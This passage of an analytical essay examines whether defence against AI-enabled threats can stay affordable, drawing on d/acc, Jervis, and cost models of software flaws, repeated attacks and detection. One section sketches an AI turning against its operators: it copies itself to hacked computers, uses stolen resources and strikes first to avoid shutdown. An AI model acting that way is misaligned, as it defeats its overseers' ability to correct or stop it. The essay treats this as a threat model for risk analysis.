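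Buterin does not reject prevention either. He writes that the most compelling criticism of d/acc came from people in AI safety who think AGI may be three years away and superintelligence another three. In that case, they argue, there isn't time to build all the defences, and governments also have to slow down the dangerous technology. His preferred response is legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe. That would give laboratories and data centres a reason to pay for their own security.

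Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years if he became convinced that liability was not enough. One way to do this could be to make industrial AI chips stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three major international bodies. Manufacturers would have to build the mechanism into the chips before anyone needed it, and the bodies would have to exist. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of a catastrophe, and he expects governments to exempt them from any rules they pass.

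### Six centuries of attack and defence

Buterin's case depends mostly on what AI may do, whereas Maxwell Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, looks at earlier technologies. Since the 1970s, the cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold, and people have invented the internet, online shopping and the smartphone. Yet viruses and ransomware do not endanger a large share of the internet economy, though someone in 1970 might have expected disaster for computer security if every terrorist had a pocket computer more powerful than anything IBM had made. By Tabarrok's figures, US military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4 per cent a year from 1980 to 2020, a nearly fivefold increase that he thinks roughly matches the growth of the economy and of its online share.

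Tabarrok finds the same stability elsewhere. The share of the world's population killed in war each year varied a great deal between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-run trend, even as armies went from swords and horses to tanks and bombers. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without any noticeable increase in biological attacks. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to be different needs a lot of evidence.

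His tentative explanation is that every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and hackers need to protect their own computers. If a new weapon makes invasion easier, each country gains as an attacker and loses as a defender, so the balance of power between them may hardly change.

This might explain why no country comes to dominate the others, but it doesn't show that protection is cheap. If two neighbours both acquire powerful missiles, they may remain evenly matched while their people become much less safe. The explanation also doesn't cover a terrorist who has almost nothing to defend.

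In a follow-up, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, Tabarrok gives another reason for stability, which bears more directly on cost. He compares pessimists about defence to people who predicted that civilisation would collapse when oil ran short because they assumed that prices would rise and nobody would find substitutes. He argues that defenders adapt, as the Secret Service did with armoured cars and protective glass when accurate rifles made it easier to shoot a president from half a kilometre away. Defenders can also afford to spend more when they have more to lose. If $10,000 worth of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will pay for any countermeasure that costs less than losing the carrier.

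This argument assumes that an affordable countermeasure exists, as one reader objects in a comment on Tabarrok's follow-up. It also limits the cost of defence only to the value of whatever is at risk. A navy can give up its carriers and use submarines if defending the carriers becomes too expensive, but humanity has no substitute for itself, so the limit is of little use when the risk is extinction.

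### Why a stable average may not reassure

In *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies that worldwide war deaths don't measure the balance between two particular opponents. When defence is strong, wars may last longer and kill more people, as the First World War did. O'Keefe suggests looking at conquest instead. Four countries now control about 30 per cent of the world's land, and he is 99 per cent confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled far less than 1 per cent. Share of land is an imperfect measure too, because states can also grow by settlement, purchase or agreement.

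The evidence on computer security has a different weakness. Companies put valuable things online only when they expect to be able to protect them. If encryption had remained easy to break, banks might have stayed offline. Losses from hacking would still look small compared with the value of the internet, because they would not include the businesses that nobody started because of poor defence.

Averages also hide years with very high death rates. The annual death rate in Tabarrok's chart ranges from roughly one to 100 per 100,000 people, and the logarithmic scale makes swings of that size look modest. O'Keefe notes that the worst wars have become deadlier. No conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000, but several later ones did. One reader suggests a less worrying explanation, that wars have come to involve more of the world at once. By that reader's figure, the English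 Civil War killed about 4.5 per cent of the population but barely affected the global total. O'Keefe accepts this as a good point, but also says that past wars have killed at most just over 1 per cent of humanity, so they give little reason to expect one that kills everybody.

O'Keefe's argument that a brief advantage may be enough is stronger. Many societies have been conquered or destroyed by stronger ones, and the losers did not benefit when the winners later had to defend themselves or when the balance eventually recovered. An AI would need an advantage only for long enough to take power permanently. The historical record is also biased, because nobody could have compiled six centuries of statistics if one of the spikes had killed everyone.

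An AI might not need to defend itself against its own weapons. O'Keefe's example is an AI that makes the air unbreathable. People would have to spend enormous sums on sealed environments, and most would probably die anyway, while a machine that no longer needed human workers could carry on without much difficulty. Tabarrok's explanation works for states because the people on both sides need breathable air.

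A reader of Tabarrok's follow-up argues that attack and defence tend to stay in balance when conditions change slowly compared with their ability to adapt, and that one side wins outright when conditions change quickly. He expects that within a few years AI will be able to guide a small group through making a potent biological weapon, which might give humanity no chance to respond. By contrast, computer security had half a century to adjust to cheap computing, and the Secret Service had even longer to adjust to rifles. Whenever the Secret Service failed, it could learn from the mistake and protect the next president.

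## The case that there is no single balance between attack and defence

Cullen O'Keefe objected that worldwide war deaths don't measure the balance between two particular opponents. His objection touches on a broader complaint that nobody can say whether defence costs too much without first saying who is attacking whom, what each side wants and on what scale. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* (2026), an essay from The Course Correct, makes this case at length. Its author thinks the most important misconception about the offence-defence balance is that there is only one.

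The author criticises "naive defensive acceleration", a version of d/acc in which safety comes mostly from inventing and spreading defensive technologies, but does not oppose defensive technology itself.

### Three imaginary countries

In the essay's main example, Countryland is flat, Nationplace is mountainous and Stateground has long coasts. Countryland wants to seize half of Nationplace. Because of the mountains, attacking would cost three times as much as defending, so the ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's is one third. (The author puts the attacker's cost first and writes 3:1.) If Countryland wants all of Nationplace, the ratio rises to 1, because Nationplace has too few people to guard everything.

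Suppose taking half of Nationplace would cost Countryland $30 billion, and stopping it would cost Nationplace $10 billion. Suppose also that taking the whole country would cost Countryland $60 billion, and stopping that would cost Nationplace $60 billion. The attacker's cost doubles, while the defender's rises sixfold. The author points out that a modest improvement in Nationplace's defences could even backfire, by persuading Countryland to try to take the whole country instead of half.

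The balance also depends on what the defender is trying to keep. Nationplace needs $60 billion only if it wants to hold every village. It might survive as a country by holding a few mountain valleys for much less. Similarly, sheltering enough people to rebuild after a catastrophe is a far smaller project than protecting everyone, so someone could reasonably call the first affordable and the second hopeless.

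The balance depends on the attacker's objective in computer security too. Smythe, in *Cult of the Cyber Offensive*, argues that American military leaders overrate attack in cyberspace partly because they equate spying and disruption with degradation, which means making information systems work less well. He thinks the expertise that degradation requires gives the defender the advantage. If he is right, a hospital might be unable, at any reasonable cost, to stop spies from copying its records, but still be able to keep its equipment running.

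### Two rivals have two balances

So far Countryland has been the attacker, but either country might attack. Suppose Nationplace has built its army for attack, and Countryland's plains are so exposed that defending half of them would cost six times as much as Nationplace's invasion. The cost ratio is then one third when Countryland attacks and six when Nationplace does.

Multiplying the two gives the compound balance, a measure the essay credits to Glaser and Kaufmann. Here it is 2. The essay takes a value above 1 to mean that both countries would rather attack than defend, although which one strikes first depends on the circumstances.

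That conclusion is too strong. The two ratios would hold if Countryland had to pay $30 billion to attack and $60 billion to defend, while Nationplace had to pay $10 billion for either. Attack would be cheaper for Countryland, but Nationplace would have no reason to prefer it on cost. The author argues that Nationplace would still prefer attack, because its advantage over Countryland is sixfold in attack and only threefold in defence. But a government has to compare its own costs of attacking and defending. If Nationplace's attack cost $20 billion and Countryland's defence cost $120 billion, the compound balance would still be 2, yet Nationplace could defend itself for half the cost of attacking.

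A compound balance above 1 therefore shows only that attack is cheaper than defence for at least one of the two countries. That may be enough to start a war, since the other country has to worry about being attacked. The measure also leaves out what each side would gain by winning.

Countryland now spends billions on a wall along its borders, which makes Nationplace's attack much more expensive:

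| | Cost ratio before the wall | Cost ratio after the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Countryland attacks Nationplace | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Nationplace attacks Countryland | 6 | 1 |
| Compound balance | 2 | 1/3 |

The wall seems to have worked, but Stateground has a secret stock of highly contagious biological weapons. It has never used them because the disease would have spread back across the border, and Stateground is too poor to protect its own people. Now that the wall, built against a different enemy, has sealed the border, Stateground can attack Countryland with much less fear of infecting itself.

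The author supposes that the compound balance between Countryland and Stateground is now 50. The geometric mean of 50 and one third (the square root of their product) is about 4, so the region as a whole favours attack even though one of its conflicts has become safer. The author admits that nobody knows the right way to combine balances, and an average can hide the conflict that matters most. If Countryland had 99 neighbours with a compound balance of one third and one with a balance of 50, the geometric mean would be about 0.35. The region would look very safe, although one neighbour could still destroy Countryland.

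A government that vaccinates its own population before releasing a virus might be a more realistic case than a wall that stops people but also happens to contain a pandemic. The vaccine is passive defence, but it also removes one of the government's main reasons not to attack. Sharing the vaccine with everybody would remove the danger, so this is a reason to care about who receives a defence and when, rather than a reason not to develop it.

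A mathematical model of two states in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a 2024 preprint, is another reason to be careful about partial improvements in defence. Each state chooses how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Both are best off when defence has a large advantage, because they can keep the peace with few weapons. As the advantage shifts to attack, their welfare falls and then partly recovers. States that start where attack is very strong could therefore become worse off as defence improves, until it has improved a great deal.

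### Jervis's two questions

Much of this goes back to political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 paper *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. The dilemma is that what one state does to protect itself often makes others less safe, so they arm in response. Jervis thought the dilemma would be milder where defence had the advantage and where states could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

Jervis separated two questions that people often treat as one. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. Jervis thought this cost ratio mostly affects arms races. The second is whether a state with a given set of forces does better to strike or to wait, which affects whether a crisis turns into a war. If a state's missiles are unprotected on the ground, it is under pressure to fire them before the enemy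 destroys them, even if neither side wanted a war.

An affordable defence budget doesn't guarantee peace, and governments can also misjudge the balance between attack and defence. In 1914, European leaders expected attack to win quickly. Trenches and machine guns turned out to favour defence overwhelmingly, and Jervis argues that armies would have rushed to their own trenches if they had known this.

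Critics of theories about the balance between attack and defence doubt that anyone can measure it apart from the skill and strategy of the people fighting. Whether the same tanks break through may depend on how good their general is. Stephen Biddle, a specialist in military strategy, argued in a 2022 article for Good Authority that skill, determination and tactics matter more than the mix of weapons, in Ukraine and elsewhere.

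Glaser and Kaufmann answer by defining the balance more narrowly. Their ratio is for one objective, taking territory, and assumes that both sides choose the best strategies and forces available to them. It treats skill separately, so a badly led army can lose a war even when the balance favours it. They think military analysts can estimate the balance much as analysts already estimate whether an offensive would succeed.

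The argument continued. An article from the Cato Institute describes the literature as confused about how to measure the balance and even about its main variables. In *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, Blagden (2021) was still asking whether a meaningful balance exists.

Many pessimists about advanced AI worry that the attacker will be much more skilful than the defender. A balance that assumes both sides always play as well as possible leaves out that difference in skill. It describes something like Ryan Greenblatt's distant world, in which technology has reached its limits and everyone has it. It gives little guidance about a year in which a hostile AI can plan a campaign better than any government can.

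### What a claim about cost has to name

Someone who calls the cost of defence unbounded therefore has to say which conflict they mean. In biology, for example, the attacker currently has the advantage, according to a 2025 report for the RAND Corporation by Casey Aveggio and colleagues (summarised in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*). Moulange agrees in *Securing the Interface*, and notes that four of the five broad asymmetries in the report favour malicious use. He writes that causing harm with biology takes much less effort than defending against it.

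"Harm" could mean making a few hundred people ill or killing most of humanity, and the two require very different weapons and defences. The cost of an attack also depends on the attacker. An interview with Moulange, published by Robert Wiblin, covers the practical laboratory skills that nobody can pick up from a web search, such as working out why an experiment has failed. Acquiring those skills might account for most of a beginner's cost but almost none of an experienced virologist's.

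Claims that defence is affordable need the same detail. Richard Socher counts weak points but doesn't specify what an attacker could do with one. Vitalik Buterin's estimates are more specific, but they apply only to a disease that spreads from person to person. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe have argued that scale matters too, because the advantage may change as both sides invest more.

Pessimists need only one conflict in which defence fails, while optimists need it to hold in all of them, as in Aaron Scher's argument about many dangerous technologies at once. Showing that the balance differs between conflicts therefore does little to refute the pessimists. If anything, it explains how they could be right about engineered pandemics even if the optimists were right about software.

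### Are political institutions neglected?

The essay concludes that people who want to prevent catastrophes put too much effort into defensive technology and too little into political institutions that build alliances, investigate risks and neutralise threats. It gives no figures for the money or number of people devoted to either, and instead cites the popularity of defensive language. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written about an "asymmetry between attack and defense in biology", and OpenAI presents its Rosalind Biodefense project as defensive acceleration.

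Those examples show that the language is popular, but not that anyone has neglected institutions. Amodei's remark is also about one field, not a single balance for everything. Even PauseAI's *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*, a campaign group's introduction to the subject, treats fake media, computer security and AI takeover as separate contests.

People who work on defence don't necessarily rely on technology alone. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity policy manager, discusses controlled access to AI tools, customer checks and screening of DNA orders, as well as vaccines and stockpiles, in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How AI Shifts the Offense-Defense Balance in Biosecurity*. Buterin, whose programme the essay treats as the standard version of defensive acceleration, also supports legal liability and, as a last resort, international control of AI chips. These examples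 don't show how people divide their effort overall, but they make it doubtful that many hold the naive view.

The essay makes a better case that technology can fail without good politics than that politics would succeed. Jervis describes one case where politics did succeed, at least for a while. After the United States took the Philippines, it could not defend them without threatening Japan's home islands. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands other than Hawaii. Japan could still have seized the Philippines, but it could not have gone much further, and an American attack on Japan became harder. This improvement did not come from a new weapon, and it lasted only as long as both governments accepted the agreement. By 1941 Japan wanted Malaya and the Dutch East Indies.

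Institutions, like walls, have different effects in different conflicts, so an alliance needs the same scrutiny. The author suggests that Countryland could remove the danger from Stateground's biological weapons by making Stateground an ally. But the alliance might alarm Nationplace, as a new army would. Jervis warns that when states expect short wars and recruit their allies in advance, they may divide into two camps and become more suspicious of each other.

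### Lone attackers and AI systems

The comparison with countries works least well for a lone attacker. A terrorist in a laboratory has no territory or population to defend, so there is no second balance to multiply by the first. Stockpiling masks won't provoke him into an arms race either. The author accepts that it makes sense here to treat the good side as always the defender. Most of the essay's warnings about provoking rivals then no longer apply, and the ordinary case for filters and vaccines is at its strongest. Alliances between governments can help to find such a person.

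An AI system that turns against its operators is harder to fit into this account. The author includes it among the opponents that people might have reason to attack first, so there would be one balance for the AI's attack on humanity and another for humanity's attempt to shut it down. But neither would stay fixed for long. While the AI runs only in its owner's data centre, switching it off may cost almost nothing. Once it has copied itself to thousands of hacked computers, finding every copy could cost more than any government can spend. Unlike a balance that depends on terrain, this one could change completely within hours.

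Countryland has to raise the money for its invasion, but an AI could use stolen computers and money, in which case its victims would pay for both the attack and the defence. And if people planned to switch the AI off as soon as they became suspicious, it would have a reason to act first. This is Jervis's second question again, and cheaper air filters would not settle it, because the answer depends on what the AI expects its operators to do and whether they can check its intentions before it can resist them.

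## How the cost of defence grows: three calculations

Even with one attacker, one target and one objective, the cost of defence can rise slowly or extremely fast as the attacker improves or the defender demands more safety. Three simple calculations show which assumptions determine how fast it rises. They cover searching software for flaws, surviving repeated attempts at a catastrophe, and keeping up with an attacker who never stops improving.

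### Searching for a million flaws

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson imagines a large program with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and can spend 1,000 hours a year testing for flaws. Brian, who defends the computer, can spend 10 million. Paddy finds about one flaw a year, and Brian can stop him only by finding the same one.

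Anderson writes that Brian finds 100,000 flaws in a year and has a 10 per cent chance of having found Paddy's, but both figures are ten times too high for Anderson's inputs. Ten million hours is 1 per cent of a billion hours, so Brian finds about 10,000 flaws and has about a 1 per cent chance of having found Paddy's. The correction strengthens Anderson's conclusion that even an attacker with modest resources can break into anything large and complex.

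The rest of the arithmetic about Paddy and Brian is not in Anderson's paper but follows from his inputs. If flaws turn up at random, the chance that Brian misses a given flaw after *T* hours is exp(−*T*/10⁹). To reduce that chance to *ε*, he needs 10⁹ × ln(1/*ε*) hours. He needs 2.3 billion hours for a 10 per cent chance of missing the flaw, 4.6 billion for 1 per cent and 6.9 billion for 0.1 per cent, so each tenfold cut in the chance takes another 2.3 billion hours.

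The number of hours Brian must spend testing therefore grows slowly but without limit as the tolerated risk approaches zero. Even the starting number can be far too high, since 2.3 billion hours would take him 230 years. If an AI system could do an hour of his testing for one cent, the same work would cost $23 million.

A better attacker doesn't increase the defender's work without limit either, because the program has a fixed number of flaws. After 13.8 billion hours of searching, Brian would expect to have missed only one of the million flaws, and Paddy couldn't find more than Brian had missed, however good he became.

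### When both sides get faster

Suppose AI makes Paddy and Brian *s* times faster. In a year Paddy finds about *s* flaws, and Brian misses each with a chance of exp(−*s*/100). At the end of the year, Paddy has an average of *s* × exp(−*s*/100) flaws that he can still use:

| Speed-up for both | Flaws Paddy finds | Chance Brian has missed each one | Flaws Paddy can still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99% | 0.99 |
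| 10 | 10 | 90% | 9.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 37% | 36.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0045% | 0.045 |

Equal progress helps Paddy until both are 100 times faster, and after that it helps Brian. Paddy becomes worse off than he was originally only once both are about 650 times faster.

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) find the same pattern, which they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. At first, more searching by both sides gives the attacker more flaws to use, because the two sides rarely find the same ones. Once both have searched a lot, the defender has found nearly all the flaws, and few are left for the attacker to use.

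They assume that discoveries rise in proportion to effort until no flaws remain, whereas Anderson's searchers keep coming across flaws they have already found. With Anderson's numbers, their formula would leave Paddy with *s* × (1 − *s*/100) flaws. This peaks at 25 when both sides are 50 times faster and reaches zero at 100. In their model, a finite amount of effort is therefore enough for complete safety, which no finite amount of random searching can guarantee.

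Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the general pattern holds under reasonable changes to their assumptions, including diminishing returns to searching for flaws. The defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which might happen if they used similar AI tools. But they also cite the security researcher Eric Rescorla's argument that attackers are unlikely to have found the flaws defenders find. They think the best study of the question supports him, though not conclusively.

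### Slow repairs, new code and unequal progress

The table counts only the flaws Paddy can still use at the end of the year, and he could have used others before Brian found them. Because Brian searches 10,000 times as much, Paddy eventually finds about 100 of the million flaws before Brian does. Speeding up both sides equally leaves that total the same, but they find the flaws sooner. At the original speed, the number of flaws Paddy can use would peak at about 37 after 100 years. At 1,000 times the speed, it would reach the same peak after about five weeks.

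If people are already using the program, faster searching makes the danger peak sooner before removing it. A developer can avoid the peak by searching before releasing the program, as Vitalik Buterin hopes developers will.

The arithmetic also assumes that Brian can repair a flaw the moment he finds it. Anderson doubts this, and expects Microsoft to start ignoring Brian because he sends so many reports. Suppose each repair takes 30 days. With both sides searching 1,000 times faster, Paddy's peak number of usable flaws rises from about 37 to 84. At 10,000 times faster, the peak is about 820, because Paddy finds that many before the first repair is complete. If repairs don't speed up with searching, more AI on both sides can keep helping the attacker.

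A software fix also protects only those who install it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a UK government finding that only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

The number of flaws can also grow. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that new features, suppliers' changes and even repairs can introduce them. Suppose programmers add 100,000 a year. Paddy will find about ten of these before Brian does each year, however fast they search, as long as both speed up equally. If both search 1,000 times faster and repairs are immediate, each flaw stays usable for about five weeks, so Paddy has about one usable flaw at any time. But if AI also leads people to write 1,000 times as much equally flawed code, he has about 1,000, the same number he would eventually have had without the faster searching or the extra code. Brian's search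 would never end, and its cost would depend on how fast people wrote new code.

Paddy and Brian may also speed up by different amounts. If Paddy became 1,000 times faster and Brian only ten times faster, Paddy would have about 905 usable flaws after a year. To keep that number down to one, Brian would need to become about 690 times faster. Even if Paddy became a million times faster, Brian would need to become only about 1,340 times faster.

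That result depends on Brian's huge initial advantage. If a small company started with the same 1,000 hours a year as Paddy, and Paddy became a thousand times faster, the company would have to become about 6.9 million times faster to limit Paddy to one flaw. It would need help from its software suppliers or a government.

But the people who find flaws may not want them fixed. Anderson describes an American intelligence agency that discovers a flaw in Windows. Reporting it would protect 250 million Americans, while keeping quiet would let the agency spy on 500 million people in Europe and Japan. The agency would also get credit for its successful operations, but might never hear about the foreign attacks it could have prevented. Some of the hours counted as Brian's may therefore help an attacker instead.

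Anderson considers ways around this calculation. If only 1 per cent of the flaws matter for security, Paddy just needs 100 helpers to compensate. A single change that removed many flaws together could help Brian more. For example, if half the flaws came from the same kind of programming mistake, a new compiler (the tool that turns a programmer's code into a working program) might remove them all. To halve his chance of missing a given flaw by searching alone, Brian would need 693 million hours of searching, which would take him 69 years.

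The third way is to make the part of the system that security depends on small enough to search completely. Anderson thought software companies were unlikely to do this soon, because it would make their platforms less convenient for the developers they wanted to attract.

### Surviving many attempts

Defenders have to succeed every time against a catastrophe that nobody could recover from, whereas an army can survive the loss of a list of informers. The number of attempts to cause such a catastrophe therefore matters as much as their quality.

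Suppose a society wants a 90 per cent chance of getting through a century without such a disaster. If there is one attempt a year, each can have at most about a one-in-1,000 chance of succeeding. If there are 1,000 attempts a year, the limit falls to about one in a million. These figures follow from ordinary probability if the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, use the same kind of formula for irreversible failures. They give the chance of disaster over a time *T* as 1 − exp(−Λ*T*), where the hazard Λ is the number of attempts a year multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds.

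What the extra safety costs depends on how quickly spending reduces an attacker's chance of success. Suppose the one-in-1,000 standard costs $1 billion:

| How the attacker's chance falls as spending rises | Cost of the one-in-a-million standard |
|---|---|
| Exponentially | about $2 billion |
| As 1/spending | $1 trillion |
| As 1/√spending | $1,000 trillion |
| It never falls below one in 100,000 | no budget is enough |

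Each of these patterns is plausible for some kind of defence. Independent barriers give the exponential pattern, as in Lohn's model, because each new barrier multiplies the attacker's chance of success by the same fraction. The chance falls as 1/spending if halving it always requires doubling the budget. The square-root pattern resembles an opinion poll, in which halving the error takes four times as many people. In Cappelen and colleagues' dartboard example, each tenfold gain in accuracy costs more than ten times as much, so the cost also rises faster than under the 1/spending pattern.

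A floor on the failure rate could come from a mistake that staff keep making, or from a flaw common to every barrier. It would be hard to notice in advance, because records of 3,000 attacks would usually show no failures whether the defence fails once in 100,000 attacks or once in a million.

If passive defence can do no better than let one attempt in 100,000 succeed, the society can still meet its target by using prevention to hold attempts to about 105 a year. Neither prevention nor passive defence has to be perfect in this case. Without the defence, if every attempt was certain to succeed, prevention would have to hold attempts to about one every 950 years.

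Counting attempts can exaggerate the danger if the attempts are not independent. A thousand releases of the same virus against the same filters may amount to a single test, because the filters either work against that virus or don't. If all the attempts in the century succeeded or failed together, a 10 per cent chance of success for each would be low enough, because the risk over the whole century would also be 10 per cent. But an attacker who learns from each failure would make later attempts more dangerous.

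A century is also an arbitrary limit. To have a good chance of surviving indefinitely, a society has to keep reducing the yearly risk, for example by halving it every decade. With exponential returns, that means adding the same amount to the annual budget each decade. If the risk falls as 1/spending, the budget has to double every decade, or grow by about 7 per cent a year. Defence would eventually absorb the whole economy unless the economy grew as fast. Under the square-root pattern, the budget has to quadruple every decade.

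### Guarding many points

The weakest-link problem has similar mathematics, but costs can rise faster because the defender has to pay to protect every point. Suppose an attacker can try all 1,000 entrances to a network, and the defender will accept a 10 per cent chance that at least one fails. If the entrances fail independently, each can have at most about a one-in-9,500 chance of failing.

Suppose an attacker can try all 1,000 entrances, and the defender wants to keep the overall chance of failure to 10 per cent. If the chance of failure at each entrance falls exponentially with spending, each costs about four times as much to guard as a single entrance held to the same overall standard, and the total is about 4,000 times as much. If the chance of failure falls as 1/spending, each costs about 950 times as much, and the total is about 950,000 times as much. If the attacker could try only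 one entrance, a 10 per cent chance of failure at each would be enough, and the total would be 1,000 times the cost of guarding one.

A single neglected entrance can waste most of this money. If 999 entrances each have a one-in-10,000 chance of failing and the last has a one-in-two chance, the attacker gets in about 55 per cent of the time. Even if the other 999 were perfect, the attacker would still get in 50 per cent of the time.

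More spending can also close the gaps altogether. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare a wall along half a border with one along all of it. The complete wall is much more than twice as effective, because an attacker can walk round half a wall. Their historical example is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany went around in 1940. Cost was apparently an important reason France hadn't extended them, and Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have been better placed if both countries had had twice the resources.

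Another calculation models a border with ten places to attack, where an attacker has to outnumber the defenders at a place two to one to break through. The defender doesn't know which place the attacker will choose. If the attacker could send its whole army to one place, the defender would need five times as many troops as the attacker, however large the attacker's army became.

But Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that only a limited number of soldiers can usefully fight in one place. Once the defender has half that number at each of the ten places, no army can break through, however large, so the cost of the defence has a ceiling. A limit on login attempts has a similar effect online, because an attacker with a million computers can't make more guesses at one account than someone with a single laptop.

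### An attacker who studies the defence

In the calculations so far, the attacker searches faster or tries more often, but does not learn to defeat the protection. *The Adversarial Discount* models an attacker whose AI makes attacks stronger and also makes the defender's tools less effective. This loss of effectiveness is the discount in the title. For instance, if the defender becomes good at detecting intruders, the attacker invests in hiding.

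Rearranged, the model's formula for one target is:

odds of a breach = starting odds × *h* ÷ (1 + *δds*)

Here *h* is the strength of the attack, *d* is how much AI the defender uses, *s* is how much useful information the defender's systems have about attacks, and *δ* is how well the defender's AI works. As the attacker invests more, *h* rises and *δ* falls.

For example, suppose the starting odds are even and *h*, *δ* and *s* all equal 1. To cut the chance of a breach to 1 per cent, the defender needs *d* = 98. If the attacker then doubles *h* and halves *δ*, the defender needs *d* = 394, about four times as much, to keep the chance at 1 per cent. When *d* is large, the chance of a breach falls roughly as 1/*d*, so the *d* needed for further safety grows much faster than the defence needed in Anderson's search.

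Whether the cost has a limit as attackers improve depends on how far *δ* can fall. In the paper's main example, *δ* falls towards zero and the defender's cost rises without limit. The cost would have a limit if some defences kept working whatever the attacker learned and *h* also levelled off. A disconnected computer or a physical filter might be such a defence, because studying it does not necessarily make it easier to defeat.

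The defender's spending also makes investment more worthwhile for the attacker, because there is more protection to undermine. But *The Adversarial Discount* finds that under certain conditions the two sides settle at steady levels of spending, wherever they start. One condition is that the defence must not lose effectiveness too quickly. This excludes exponential loss, for example, because it could produce more than one stable outcome.

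A stable outcome may still be unsafe. Each side stops increasing its spending when a further increase would cost more than it would gain. If the attacker's progress quadruples *h*/*δ*, the defender in the model accepts twice the chance of a breach. That may be reasonable for a shop, but it is little help if a breach would be a catastrophe. The attacker also stops only because further attacks wouldn't be profitable, so an attacker who cares little about money may not stop.

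The paper's main result concerns a defender with many targets to protect. It assumes that the defender's capacity to process warning signs is spread over all of them, and that warnings from one can help to detect attacks on another. When that capacity is fixed, the relative effectiveness of attack and defence at the outset is proportional to:

*N* ÷ (1 + *γ*(*N* − 1))

*N* is the number of targets, and *γ* measures how useful warnings from one target are to the others, from 0 for useless to 1 for fully useful. Suppose an extra unit of attack is half as effective as an extra unit of defence when there is one target. With 100 targets, it becomes 50 times as effective if warnings aren't shared, but remains half as effective if sharing is full. Even with modest sharing (*γ* = 0.1), it is about 4.6 times as effective at 100 targets, and this part of the attacker's advantage never exceeds a factor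 of 5 however many targets there are.

*The Adversarial Discount* says full sharing completely neutralises the attacker's advantage from having more targets. This is true of the ratio, but the chance of at least one breach can still grow with the number of targets. If full sharing kept the risk at each of 1,000 independent targets to one in 1,000, that chance would be about 63 per cent.

The result also applies only to detection, which is mostly active defence, and not to locks or filters. If the capacity to process warnings grew automatically with the number of targets, adding targets would not weaken the defence of any one of them, even without sharing. The author argues that organisations will share too little because each bears the cost of sharing while others get much of the benefit. This is a standard economic argument and not a result of the model, which has only one defender.

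### Paying once or paying every year

Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, study what happens if attackers never stop improving. Their preliminary paper concerns AI agents in finance, such as those that make payments or trade. They compare removing a dangerous capability with relying on detection, which defenders have to keep renewing as attackers learn to evade it. If a bank withdrew an AI agent's authority to make large, irreversible payments, for example, an intruder could not use that authority, however clever it became.

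In their model, the attacker's capability grows at a rate *g*, and detection has to grow in proportion. Future costs are discounted at a rate *r*, meaning that a payment counts for less the later it falls due. The total cost of detection over all future years is then a constant divided by *r* − *g*. In their illustration, *r* is 10 per cent, removing the capability costs 2 units, and detection costs the following:

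| Yearly growth in attackers' capability | Total discounted cost of detection |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5 |
| 3.75% | 8 |
| 5% | 10 |
| 9% | 50 |
| 10% or more | infinite |

In Nagaraj and Lee's formula, the total cost of defence becomes infinite only when growth reaches the discount rate. They give the defender a budget of 8 and say that no finite budget is enough once growth exceeds 3.75 per cent, but the formula shows only that a budget of 8 is too small above that rate. At 5 per cent growth, a budget of 10 would be enough.

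Even then, the total cost of detection is infinite because it includes every future year. Each year's cost is finite, and a defender whose income grew as fast as the attacker's capability could pay it with a constant share of that income. Over only ten years, the discounted total would be about 8.6 units if capability grew by 20 per cent a year. If capability grew about 2.7-fold every year, the total would be about 4,500 units, which is finite but could be more than the defender can afford.

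The comparison also depends on the assumption that detection must grow in proportion to the attacker's capability. Brian's searching had to grow only with the logarithm of Paddy's, which is far slower. The two measures also protect against different things, as Nagaraj and Lee point out. In their model, detection limits reversible harm, and removing the capability prevents irreversible harm. Spending 2 units on removal therefore does not provide the same protection as spending 50 units on detection.

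Removal is not always possible. People will always need to breathe, and although a bank can limit what its own AI agents do, those limits don't bind an attacker's AI. In the model, removal is also a one-time cost, although a bank that gives up instant payments may lose customers every year.

Nagaraj and Lee classify removal as prevention, but it also resembles passive defence, because a payment system that cannot send more than $1 million at a time limits the harm no matter who gives the order. Their argument supports lasting protection over constant monitoring, and much of passive defence is lasting.

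When removal is impossible, defenders can harden a system gradually. In the model, each unit of hardening cuts the risk of irreversible harm by the same fraction. Each doubling of the attacker's capability therefore requires the same amount of extra hardening, whereas detection has to double. This advantage is limited if more capable attackers also open new weak points, which defenders then have to close. In that case, the cost of hardening also grows without limit as *g* approaches *r*, and its ratio to the cost of detection settles at a fixed value. The ratio falls to zero only if attackers open no new weak points.

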